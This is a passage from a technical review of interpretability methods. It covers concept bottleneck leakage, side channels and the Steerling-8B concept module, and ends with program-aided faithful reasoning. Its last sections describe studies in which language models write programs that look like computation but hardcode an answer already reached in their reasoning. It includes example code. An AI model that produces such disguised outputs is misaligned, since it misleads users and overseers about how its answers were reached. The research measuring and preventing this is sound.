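Almudévar and colleagues' minimal concept bottleneck model tries to give each score a definite meaning by penalising I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that a score Zⱼ carries about the input X beyond its concept Cⱼ. The encoder adds random noise to the scores, so each input x produces a distribution of possible scores, p(z | x). Let p(z | c) be the distribution over all inputs with concept value c. If the score depends only on the concept, the two distributions are the same. The information is the average difference between them:

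I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = average of D(p(z | x) ‖ p(z | c))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only if they are identical. Nobody knows p(z | c) exactly, so Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution q(z | c) that they choose in advance. This gives

average of D(p(z | x) ‖ q(z | c)) = I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) + average of D(p(z | c) ‖ q(z | c))

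The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is never smaller than the information to be limited. Training can therefore reduce the left side, which is easy to calculate. For a yes-or-no concept, q is a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 3 for yes and −3 for no. If the encoder's noise also has variance 1 and its score is centred on f(x), the penalty for one input is half the squared distance between f(x) and the target of 3 or −3.

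Suppose the encoder centres its scores for white gills on 3.1 for poisonous mushrooms and 2.9 for safe ones. The penalty is 0.1² / 2 = 0.005 natural units, or about 0.007 bits, so the score can leak at most 0.007 bits on average among these mushrooms.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant factors, such as the colour of a wall, out of the concepts. They then measured the share of uncertainty about these factors that the scores removed beyond what the true concepts removed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strongest penalty they tried. The datasets are MPI3D and Shapes3D (images of simple objects), CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs), CUB (birds) and AwA2 (other animals).

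| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, ordinary | Uncertainty removed, penalised | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed the extra information from the simple images but hardly any of it from CIFAR-10. Concept accuracy fell by half a point at most. The large losses in label accuracy show that the concepts contributed little to the ordinary models' answers. On Shapes3D, the ordinary model named the object's shape correctly every time, even though the concepts it was supposed to use hardly help to identify shape.

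With a weaker penalty, the Shapes3D scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted factors, but label accuracy stayed at 100%, compared with about 30% for models with hard concepts. The weakly penalised scores must have leaked something that the measurement did not cover, presumably the shape itself. An auditor who looks only for particular omitted factors can miss leakage of the label, which is the most useful leak.

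The measurement also gives a different result for energy-based models than Skirzyński and colleagues' leakage table does. On Shapes3D, an energy-based model's internal representation removed 47.1% of the uncertainty about the omitted factors, far more than the ordinary bottleneck's did.

Weak and medium penalties gave the best results under intervention on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, especially when the tester corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, the designs performed almost identically.

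### The case for keeping some leakage

Almudévar and colleagues accept lower accuracy in exchange for answers that rely on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the loss too large for most real tasks, since the concept lists for those tasks are usually incomplete. He cites user studies in which people valued interpretability but put accuracy first, and proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it.

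He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation can be split into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone, subject to two conditions. One is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The residuals together, R, must contain what the input reveals about the label Y beyond the concepts C. The other is localisation:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

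Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of the other concepts and C₋ᵢ for their true values. The part that an intervention changes must add as much information about the label as the concept itself would. When this holds, a user who corrects the concept changes only the model's value for that concept.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the label after an intervention has set every concept to its true value. If interventions leave the residual alone and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

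H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can lower the loss only by putting more useful information into the residual. This ensures sufficiency but not localisation. For localisation, he relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Using the concept values that an intervention supplies is simpler than encoding the same information a second time elsewhere, so he expects the network to learn to do that.

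His main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. He gave one model 500 extra units without labels and trained it with the new loss. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with no extra units. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, and the larger one's accuracy over the whole range of interventions was also higher. (The extra units are a side channel in the terms used here, but Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as a form of leakage.)

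He then compared which inputs had the five largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. Without the new loss, the model with extra units and the independent one shared only 2.01. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts much as the other does, and that it's unclear in what sense it is less interpretable.

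The overlap is good evidence that the model uses sensible concepts, but it doesn't show how much of the answer those concepts account for, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If all the units are about equally active, 500 weights of 0.1 can add up to 50, while 22 weights of 1 add up to 22. The extra units also matter a great deal for accuracy, since the leaky model named the right species for at least 49% of the birds that the independent model got wrong. Someone who reads the 22 concepts for one of these birds may have no way to tell why the model chose that species.

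Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions, so a partial explanation from an accurate model is the better choice. An incomplete list does rule out a full explanation of the correct label, which depends on things the list omits, but it doesn't rule out a full explanation of the model's own answer. A model that passes on only hard concepts computes its answer from them even when the answer is wrong, so a user can follow the calculation and see which distinction the list is missing.

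Another of his experiments weakens the evidence from interventions. He took an ordinary network, picked 22 of its units and trained it with the new loss, without training those units to predict concepts. The rest of the layer also fed into the answer, so the units were not a bottleneck. Even so, setting the units to the true concept values improved accuracy. A model can therefore learn to respond well to corrections while getting much of its answer from elsewhere.

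Leaked information also has to survive corrections to the concepts to be useful. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, ordinary soft models trained with the new loss started out more accurate than independent models, but became less accurate as their concepts were corrected. Each correction overwrote a score that had been carrying other information. Concept embedding models and models with extra units did not have this problem.

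The robot task also shows that a model can fail to use leaked information when the inputs change. With the incomplete list, a concept embedding model was 85.8% accurate, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary bottleneck, so the extra information helped. But 40% of the test robots had kinds of feet absent from the training data. The model's vectors still contained the shape of these feet, and a probe trained on such robots could recover it 99% of the time. A probe trained on the familiar feet recovered it only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run, and the model's label predictor made little use of it. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model did no better than a network without concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make interventions less reliable when the inputs change.

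Small amounts of leakage may not improve accuracy much. In Parisini and colleagues' artificial tasks with missing concepts, soft models with a high λ scored within about 2 points of hard ones. The large gains on the clothing and bird tasks came from models that leaked freely or had a wide side channel.

The defence is strongest for a user such as a radiologist, who can examine the X-ray, correct a finding and benefit from a more accurate second opinion. It is weaker for an agency that has to state its grounds for refusing an application. If the decision partly rests on information outside the listed concepts, the stated grounds are incomplete, however well the system responds to corrections. The agency would do better with hard concepts and independent training, and should add concepts to the list if accuracy is too low.

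### Concepts with the right value and the wrong source

None of these measures shows which part of an image a concept score came from. A model with hard concepts and independent training has no leakage by any of these measures, but it may still predict a bird's leg colour from its head.

A locality test checks for this by changing a part of the input unrelated to the concept. Editing the bird's head in a photograph should not change the score for leg colour, but recolouring the legs should. Espinosa Zarlenga cites 2025 work by Raman and colleagues as evidence that concept representations may depend on parts of the input outside the concept's location. Parisini and colleagues suggest that a better concept encoder usually solves problems of this kind. It may not help with the bird concepts, because their recorded values depend on the species and a better encoder could just get better at recognising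 the species.

A model can also reach the right answers through concepts whose meanings don't match their names. Marconato and colleagues study this problem, called a reasoning shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues extended their work in 2025 to models that learn the final rule along with the concepts.

Suppose a mushroom system has to apply the fixed rule "not safe if there is both a ring and a cup", and it learns from the final answers alone. It could report the ring under "cup" and the cup under "ring". Swapping the two entries doesn't change the rule's result, so every answer would still be right. If rings and cups are equally common, surplus accuracy, concept-task leakage and interconcept leakage are all zero. Replacing both entries with their true values leaves every answer unchanged, so the intervention score is zero too.

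Correcting a single entry does reveal the problem. For a mushroom with a ring but no cup, the system reports a cup but no ring and answers "safe", as the rule requires. If a user sees the ring and corrects that entry, the form lists both features and the answer changes to "not safe". Comparing the entries with the mushrooms themselves would expose the swap sooner, so labelling the concepts for a small test set is worthwhile even if training doesn't require them.

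## Paths around the concepts, in classifiers and in language models

Even accurate concepts without leakage explain little if the model can reach its answer by another route. Many builders add such a route, called a side channel, because concept lists are rarely complete and a model with a strict bottleneck cannot use information the list leaves out. Kalampalikis and colleagues' clothing classifier, for example, was far more accurate with a side channel than without one.

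### Hybrid and residual classifiers

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes all these designs with one scheme. One component computes the concepts C from the input X, another computes the side channel's content Z from X, and a third computes the answer Y from C and Z. The designs differ mainly in the form of Z.

In a hybrid model, Z is a single number. A simple predictor turns the concepts into a score, and a neural network that reads the input adds its own number to it:

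score = f(C) + Z(X)

Suppose a positive score means "not safe". The mushroom form contributes +1 and the side channel contributes −3, so the total is −2 and the system answers "safe", even though a reader can see only the +1.

In a residual model, Z is a list of numbers without assigned meanings, and a neural network computes the answer from Z and the concepts. Concept embedding models also belong here, because the vectors they compute for each concept contain other information from the input.

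Some side channels look like explanations. Deep Concept Reasoner uses a neural network to write a logical rule for each input, then applies the rule to the concepts. For a mushroom, the network might write "not safe if there is a ring and a cup". This rule is easy to read, but the reader cannot tell why the network chose it over "not safe if there is a cup", which would have given the same answer. The network could even write "not safe, whatever the concepts", in which case the side channel alone would decide the answer.

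Builders may also need a side channel because the final predictor is too simple. Suppose a mushroom is deadly if it has a ring or a cup but not both. A linear predictor can only add up weighted entries, so it cannot compute this from the entries for ring and cup, even though they contain all the information it needs. A side channel can supply "ring without cup" and "cup without ring" as two extra inputs for the predictor to add. The final calculation is easy to follow, but it depends mainly on these extra inputs, which the side channel does not label.

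### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra measure how much a model needs its side channel by running it in two modes. In the default mode, the side channel works normally. In the bottleneck mode, they replace its content with something that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, so the input can affect the answer only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer:

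SIS = average over x of 1[y(x) = ȳ(x)]

Here y(x) is the default answer, ȳ(x) is the answer in bottleneck mode, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. If switching off the side channel changes 250 answers out of 1,000, the score is 75%.

A score from a finite test set has a margin of error. For n independent test cases, the probability that the measured score is wrong by at least ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 cases, this gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points. (Debot and Marra give 2 points in their own example, which would take about 4,600 cases.)

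A high score is less informative when one answer is very common. If 95% of the test mushrooms are safe, an accurate model that predicts "safe" whenever its side channel is off will still score about 95%. Debot and Marra use adjusted versions of accuracy and SIS on one of their datasets partly for this reason. The score also doesn't measure how much the side channel contributes when both routes agree. If the form supplies +1 and the side channel, whose average is zero, supplies +5, switching off the side channel leaves the answer unchanged even though it supplied five-sixths of the total.

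Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. The first was to predict whether people in celebrity photographs were labelled male, young or attractive, using other attributes such as blond hair as concepts. These concepts are not enough to determine the labels. The second was to add two handwritten digits, using the digits themselves as concepts, which do determine the sum. All the models passed on hard concepts, and the training signal from the answer could not alter the concept scores, so leakage is unlikely to explain the results.

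Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task with a neural network as the predictor, where they did not need a side channel. Training rewards correct answers whether they come from the concepts or the side channel, so a complete list of concepts does not by itself make a model use them.

The remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the model's predicted probabilities in the two modes. With this penalty, models whose predictor was a neural network learned to add accurately without the side channel. Models with linear predictors were accurate only when they depended completely on the side channel.

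Concept Memory Reasoner, a design whose side channel picks one rule from a learned set, had the same problem at first, although its rules together could have expressed the sum. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it scored nearly perfectly on both accuracy and independence.

For the photographs, the penalty lets the builder choose how much accuracy to give up. The drop can be small, as the most accurate linear models reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel units when the model was trained without the penalty, but to concepts such as grey hair when it was trained with it.

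### Using the concepts and needing the side channel

Other researchers have tried to make models use their concepts more. Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the side channel at random during training, so the predictor must learn to predict without it. Another method trains one part of the model to answer from the concepts alone and a second part to improve on that answer. In Debot and Marra's tests on the photographs, both methods raised independence less than the direct penalty did.

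A model can use its concepts heavily and still rely on its side channel. Suppose the mushroom form contributes either +2 or −2, and the side channel contributes a number equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and +3. Reversing the form changes the answer whenever the side channel's number lies between −2 and +2, which is two-thirds of the time. An auditor who tested the system by changing the form would therefore find it very responsive. But in one case out of six, the side channel outweighs the form and reverses the answer the form alone would give.

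Responding well to corrections is therefore a weaker requirement than not needing the side channel. Meeting the stronger requirement tends to help meet the weaker one, and the penalty on differences between the two modes made models respond better when Debot and Marra corrected their concepts.

Even a side channel that duplicates none of the concepts' information can decide which species the model names. For example, it could carry only belly colour when belly colour is missing from the concept list. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score fails to detect the opposite case, because it depends only on what information the concepts contain. A side channel could copy all the concepts into a form nobody can read, and the predictor could use only the copy. The score would be perfect, but editing the named concepts would have no effect.

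### Concept layers in language models

Nobody can list everything that affects the next word of a text, so a language model with a concept layer almost has to have a side channel. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CB-LLM, a design for classifying and generating text. The classifier scores a text on a list of concepts and computes the class from these scores with a linear layer. The generator's side channel is an unlabelled layer beside the concept layer, and both layers contribute to the next word. Training is meant to remove information about the concepts from the unlabelled layer, so that turning a concept up or down has more effect on the text, but it does not limit how much the model relies on the other information in that layer.

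CB-LLM's concept lists are specific to a task. Madsen and colleagues note that its concepts for news articles are categories such as world, sport, business and technology news. Their own model, Steerling-8B, is a general text generator with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 labelled concepts. It can fill in blanks in any order within blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models write from left to right.

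People could not label enough text for such a model, so Madsen and colleagues automated the work. A language model attached descriptive tags to 44 million short passages, and the researchers grouped the tags into concepts, including broad themes such as sports and tones such as sarcasm. A smaller model then labelled 11 billion passages with these concepts.

In a test of the names, people saw the words most typical of a concept and rated possible names for it without knowing where each had come from. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written from the same words. This is good evidence that people can understand the names, but it does not show what the trained model's concept scores encode.

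### Dividing a state without changing it

Steerling-8B first processes the text with a transformer, the type of layered network behind most language models. After 32 layers, each position in the text has a state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. The final layer of an ordinary model computes the scores for the possible words directly from h, but in Steerling-8B a concept module first divides h into three parts.

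The first part, k̂, comes from the labelled concepts. The module computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept, multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results. The second part, û, comes in the same way from 101,196 unlabelled units whose content the model works out for itself. (Madsen and colleagues call them unknown concepts.) The third is the residual, defined as whatever is left:

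ε = h − k̂ − û

The module then passes on the sum of the three parts:

k̂ + û + ε = h

The state passed on exactly equals the original state for any values of k̂ and û, even if the concept names are random strings of letters, because the residual makes up the difference. The module therefore does not restrict what can reach the output, whereas the form in the strict mushroom system does.

The division does make it possible to split each word's score exactly. Let W_y be the final layer's weights for word y. Its score, or logit, is

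ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

Each labelled concept contributes its activation times the match between its vector and W_y. A concept with an activation of 0.5 and a match of 4 contributes 2 points. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score by exactly 2 if the program keeps the residual at its old value. If the program recalculates the residual after the edit, the residual absorbs the 2 points and the score stays the same. Anyone who builds or tests such a model needs to check which of these the program does.

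### Four losses and teacher forcing

Since the equation balances whatever the concepts mean, their meaning and their importance have to come from training. Madsen and colleagues combine four losses:

1. The language-modelling loss rewards the model for predicting the hidden words correctly.
2. The concept loss compares the labelled activations with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines the activations of the passage's hidden words into the probability that at least one expresses the concept, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ). Two words with activations of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
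3. The reconstruction loss trains û to match what remains of h after subtracting the part that the correct labels would give.
4. The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, to discourage the unlabelled units from repeating what the labelled concepts already represent.

The reconstruction loss makes the residual small by training the unlabelled units to capture as much as possible of what the labelled concepts leave out. Training also drops parts of the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, which discourages the model from relying on it. As with concept scores, k̂ and û can be uncorrelated without being independent.

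Madsen and colleagues recognise that the language-modelling loss could push extra information into the labelled activations. To prevent this, they use teacher forcing. At some training steps, they replace the predicted k̂ with one computed from the correct labels, so extra information in the model's own activations cannot help it predict words. This resembles independent training in classifiers.

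The replacement happens at every step at first, and its probability falls to 50% during the main training run. It then falls to zero during mid-training, a shorter run on 150 billion tokens, because the finished model will have to work without correct labels. Since the protection ends before training does, leakage could still develop.

The paper's four measures of interpretability would not necessarily detect it, because none of them measures what an activation reveals beyond its label. They cover how well the activations match the labels, how strongly k̂ and û are correlated, how much of a word's score comes from outside the residual, and whether each concept's vector favours words that fit its name. Teacher forcing does seem to help the words fit the names. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that fit was rated about 3.7 out of 5 on average when the probability of teacher forcing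 stayed at 50%, and about 2.6 when it fell to zero during the main run.

### What the contribution score counts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, and presents this as evidence that predictions flow through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues define the measure, called concept contribution, as

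(|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y|) / (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y|)

and average it over many predictions. It was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after mid-training, and 0.893 after a final stage that taught the model to follow instructions.

The formula counts the unlabelled units as concepts. Suppose the labelled concepts contribute 1 point to a word's score, the unlabelled units 7 and the residual 2. Concept contribution is then (1 + 7) / (1 + 7 + 2) = 0.8, but the labelled concepts supply only 0.1 of the total. With a value of 0.89, the concepts a person can read could therefore supply almost any share of the score.

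Madsen and colleagues' own definition of a concept makes this hard to justify. They define a concept as a variable the model computes with, paired with a description a person can understand. An unlabelled unit has no description until someone writes one after training, and that description needs the same checks as any other after-the-fact explanation.

One of their small-scale experiments shows that the measure can rise without any improvement in the readable part. They compress the vectors for the unlabelled units to save memory. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a concept contribution of about 0.90 with these vectors uncompressed and about 0.80 with them compressed. The labelled concepts' vectors fitted their names equally well in both versions.

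The absolute values in the formula can also hide cancellation. If the labelled concepts contribute +5, the unlabelled units −5 and the residual +1, concept contribution is 10/11, or about 0.91. But the word's final score is 1, the same as the residual's contribution alone.

Removing the residual is a more direct test, and the results depend on when the residual is removed. Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without one, so concept contribution was 1 by construction. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the same model with a residual. Guessing among the four choices gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing, and the researchers decided to keep the residual.

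Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results may be right, since the larger model had already learned to work with random gaps in the residual and has far more capacity. But both tests left the unlabelled units in place. A test modelled on the Sidechannel Independence Score would hold the unlabelled units and the residual at their averages and count how often the model still produced the same word.

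### Scaling up the concept module

Madsen and colleagues also trained a series of smaller models, with backbones (the part without the concept module) of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained two kinds, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blanks, each with and without the concept module. All four measures of interpretability improved with more training compute. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale.

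The improvement in the four measures is fairly clear, although concept contribution at every scale includes the unlabelled units. The claim about how the concept module affects performance is less certain. All the models used the same list of concepts, so the module made up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest concept models and makes the larger ones appear to improve faster. A full-size model trained on the same data without concepts would give a cleaner comparison.

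The fitted curves predicted the large model's loss reasonably well, forecasting 2.61 for Steerling-8B when the measured loss was 2.72. Before instruction training, the model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so part of any gap comes from Steerling-8B's shorter training.

### Concepts that arrive after the computation

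The concept module comes after all 32 layers of the transformer, so the next word may already be determined before the module computes any activations. In the mushroom example, the state may already favour "deadly" when it reaches the module, and that may be why a concept such as "poisoning" is active. A report that "poisoning" raised the score for "deadly" would then be arithmetically correct, but a reader could not learn from it whether the gills, the cup or the oak had mattered. Steerling-8B has a separate method for estimating which input words affected the output, which uses the blank token from training to represent a missing word.

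Steering the model toward or away from a concept does not test the activations either, because it does not set the concept's activation to a chosen value while leaving everything else alone. To amplify a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its vector to the model's internal state at every layer from a chosen point onward. The later layers process the changed state, so the labelled part, the unlabelled part and the residual can all change. To suppress a concept, they subtract its vector in the same way and also directly lower the scores of words that the vector favours. Successful steering shows that the vector is a useful control, but it is weak evidence that the activation helped produce the original answer.

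Steering worked poorly after the main training run. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. So during mid-training, they added concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the matching concept and favouring words typical of it.

To measure the effect, they had a language model rate generated texts from 0 to 2, once for how clearly the texts expressed the concept and once for quality. Steering after the main run averaged 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, and mid-training raised these to 1.25 and 1.06. Describing the concept in the prompt gave 0.91 and 1.59 after the main run, so steering expressed the concept more strongly but produced worse text.

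### A test on medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave the model 400 short clinical cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real patient messages, and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. The model detected 47 of the 132 hazards in the physician-written half and missed the other 85.

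For each case, they picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, usually of the same kind. They fixed these activations at chosen values while the model wrote its answer, and did the same with randomly chosen concepts as a control. The table gives the results for the physician-written cases. The "high value" is the 95th percentile of the activations in correctly detected cases.

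| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Every intervention lost more detections than it gained, and intervening on hazard concepts did no better than intervening on random ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from a general disturbance of the model's output. Because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01, they also argue that the concepts contribute very little to the model's state.

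The conclusion about disturbance fits the data well. The argument from small activations is weaker, since only a few of 33,732 concepts should apply to any one case. If 0.08% of them exceed 0.01, that is still about 27 concepts per case, and a handful of active concepts can matter a great deal. (Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but the list covers all kinds of text, so many of them have nothing to do with triage.)

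The experiment is also a poor test of what the concepts do when they are strongly active. The hazard concepts' activations averaged only about 0.05 in both detected and missed cases, so setting them to zero changed little. The tests that set activations to 1 went well above 0.63, the highest value the model had produced on any case.

Random variation may explain many of the changed answers. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline answers at random, and mention switching to repeatable output only for steering tests on a different model. If they sampled the steered answers too, some would have changed without any steering. If the model had redrawn every answer with a one-in-three chance of reporting a hazard, about 28 missed hazards would have become detections and about 31 detections would have become misses. The results for random concepts were close to these numbers, at 26 and 29.

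The model was not good at the task to begin with. Across all 400 cases, it reported a hazard in 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. The study probably tested a base model without instruction training, since that was all Guide Labs had released in February 2026, a month before the study. Adjusting 20 concepts after the last layer is unlikely to fix a model that can barely tell hazardous messages from harmless ones.

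The scoring adds more uncertainty. A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". It missed instructions for the care coordinator to contact the patient's provider, and it would have counted a statement that there was no need to call 911. With a refined list of phrases, the number of hazards detected in the full set rose from 51 to 62 out of 144. Basu and colleagues point out that the same scoring applied with and without steering, so it should not favour either condition.

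Basu and colleagues also used a different method from the one Madsen and colleagues recommend. They replaced the activations in the concept module, after the transformer had finished, whereas Madsen and colleagues add concept vectors at earlier layers. The triage results are therefore weak evidence of how well the recommended steering would work. They are more relevant to the explanations, which describe a prediction in terms of the concept module's activations.

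Basu and colleagues also tried a method closer to earlier-layer steering on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model without a concept module. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for detected and missed hazards, and added it at a late layer. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. They did not finish the control with a random direction at that strength. At half the strength, adding a random direction lost more detections than it gained, while adding the calculated difference still gained more than it lost.

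A probe on Qwen's internal states distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, but the model's answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues interpret this as a large gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. Part of the probe's success may come from writing style, because the physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. Guessing "hazard" for every physician-written case would give an AUC of about 0.83. The refined list of phrases also raised Qwen's detection rate to 73%, so the gap is probably much smaller than the first figures suggest.

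## Handing the last step to a program or a separate reader

Even when a language model has a concept layer, information can reach the output by other routes. A designer can close those routes by giving the last step to a component that receives only a written intermediate result, not the question. This component can be a program interpreter, which follows fixed rules, or a language model.

### Running the explanation as a program

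Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model translate each question into a program, which an interpreter then ran. In one of their word problems, Rob takes two hours to shingle a house, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that. The question is how many minutes Royce takes. Without its comments and with shorter names, the model's program is:

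```
rob = 2 * 60
royce = 2 * rob + 40
answer = royce
```

The interpreter returns 280, which is correct. When the same model reasoned in ordinary sentences, it wrote that 2 × 2 + 40 was 80 + 40 and answered 120.

The interpreter has no access to the question, so this is a strict chain. It also gives every symbol a fixed, public meaning, whereas a trained predictor can learn to use a concept score in ways its name doesn't suggest. The execution step is therefore faithful by construction. If someone changes Rob's time to `3 * 60`, the answer changes to 400, as the program implies.

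This guarantee covers only the code. Lyu and colleagues' programs also contain comments that divide the problem into sub-questions and quote the sentences that support each step. The interpreter skips these comments, and in the main experiments nothing forced the code to agree with them, so the guarantee doesn't help someone who can't read Python and relies on the comments.

The accuracy results are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI withdrew in March 2023.

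| Task | Reasoning in sentences | Program and interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| General knowledge in several steps (StrategyQA) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points when Codex had to predict the program's result itself, so accuracy depended heavily on the interpreter. StrategyQA depends more on recalling facts than on calculation, and Codex also made many syntax errors in Datalog, the logic language it had to use for that dataset.

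### The unexplained translation

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain how the model gets from the question to the program. The reasoning can also contain errors when the answer is correct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan consists of Pakistan, Afghanistan and India. Human reviewers judged the reasoning behind correct answers to be fully correct over 90% of the time for word problems but only 66.7% of the time for StrategyQA, where a yes-or-no answer is easy to get right by luck.

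*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system and claims faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. This condition conflates faithfulness with correctness, because a program that misrepresents the question still shows accurately how the system calculated its wrong answer. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the program with the question.

More recent work sometimes claims too much. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes its solver's output as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment. Its system returns error messages to the language model until the code runs. This catches code that crashes, but it can miss code that solves a different problem from the user's.

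### Programs that already contain the answer

A model can also work out the answer before it writes the program. This program for the Royce problem gives the right result:

```
rob = 2 * 60
royce = 2 * rob + 40
answer = 280
```

The first two lines look like an explanation but have no effect on the answer. Execution is still faithful, because the answer does come from the constant in the last line. Changing Rob's time to three hours exposes the problem, because the program still returns 280. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) distinguishes such programs, in which a constant overrides real code, from programs that contain only the constant.

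Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often this happens with models that reason at length before writing code. Three models wrote 2,000 programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. In 77% of cases, the model had already worked out a complete answer in its reasoning. Most programs nevertheless computed the answer afresh. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of it from the reasoning:

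- 47 returned a constant, and 40 of these came from one model on one scheduling task.
- 88 fixed some decisions in advance, such as the order in which to meet friends, and computed the rest.
- 28 did search for an answer, but in a way that led to the one the model had already found.

A language model assigned these labels. A person who could see its evidence agreed with it on 38 of 40 programs.

Checking only a program's output does not reveal whether the answer was hardcoded. All 26 hardcoded programs passed when the model's reasoning had reached a correct answer, and none of the 19 did when it had reached a wrong one. Of the 84 programs that computed the answer afresh when the reasoning was wrong, 32% were right, but 37 gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning, perhaps because the model had misread the problem both times.

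Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves almost eliminated the 40 hardcoded scheduling programs, but many programs still followed an order of meetings that the model had chosen in its reasoning. Hiding the values is more reliable. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders, and the program received the real values only when it ran. In the Royce problem, the model would see D1 and D2 instead of "2 hours" and "40 minutes", so it could not write 280.

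On two scheduling tasks, using placeholders cut the text in which the models solved the problem themselves by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. The method only works when a problem's values can be separated from its structure. The model can also still fix some choices in advance, for example by writing a program that always puts the meeting with Person2 first.

Another check is whether a program applies a suitable mathematical concept, such as Euclid's algorithm for finding a greatest common divisor. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025) examines generated programs in this way. A program that only returns a constant would fail the check.

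### Modules that do one another's work

In Python, addition always means addition. In a neural module network, each operation is itself a trained neural network, so its name is no guarantee of what it does. To count the black dogs in a photograph, such a system might run this program:

```
count(filter[black](find[dogs]))
```

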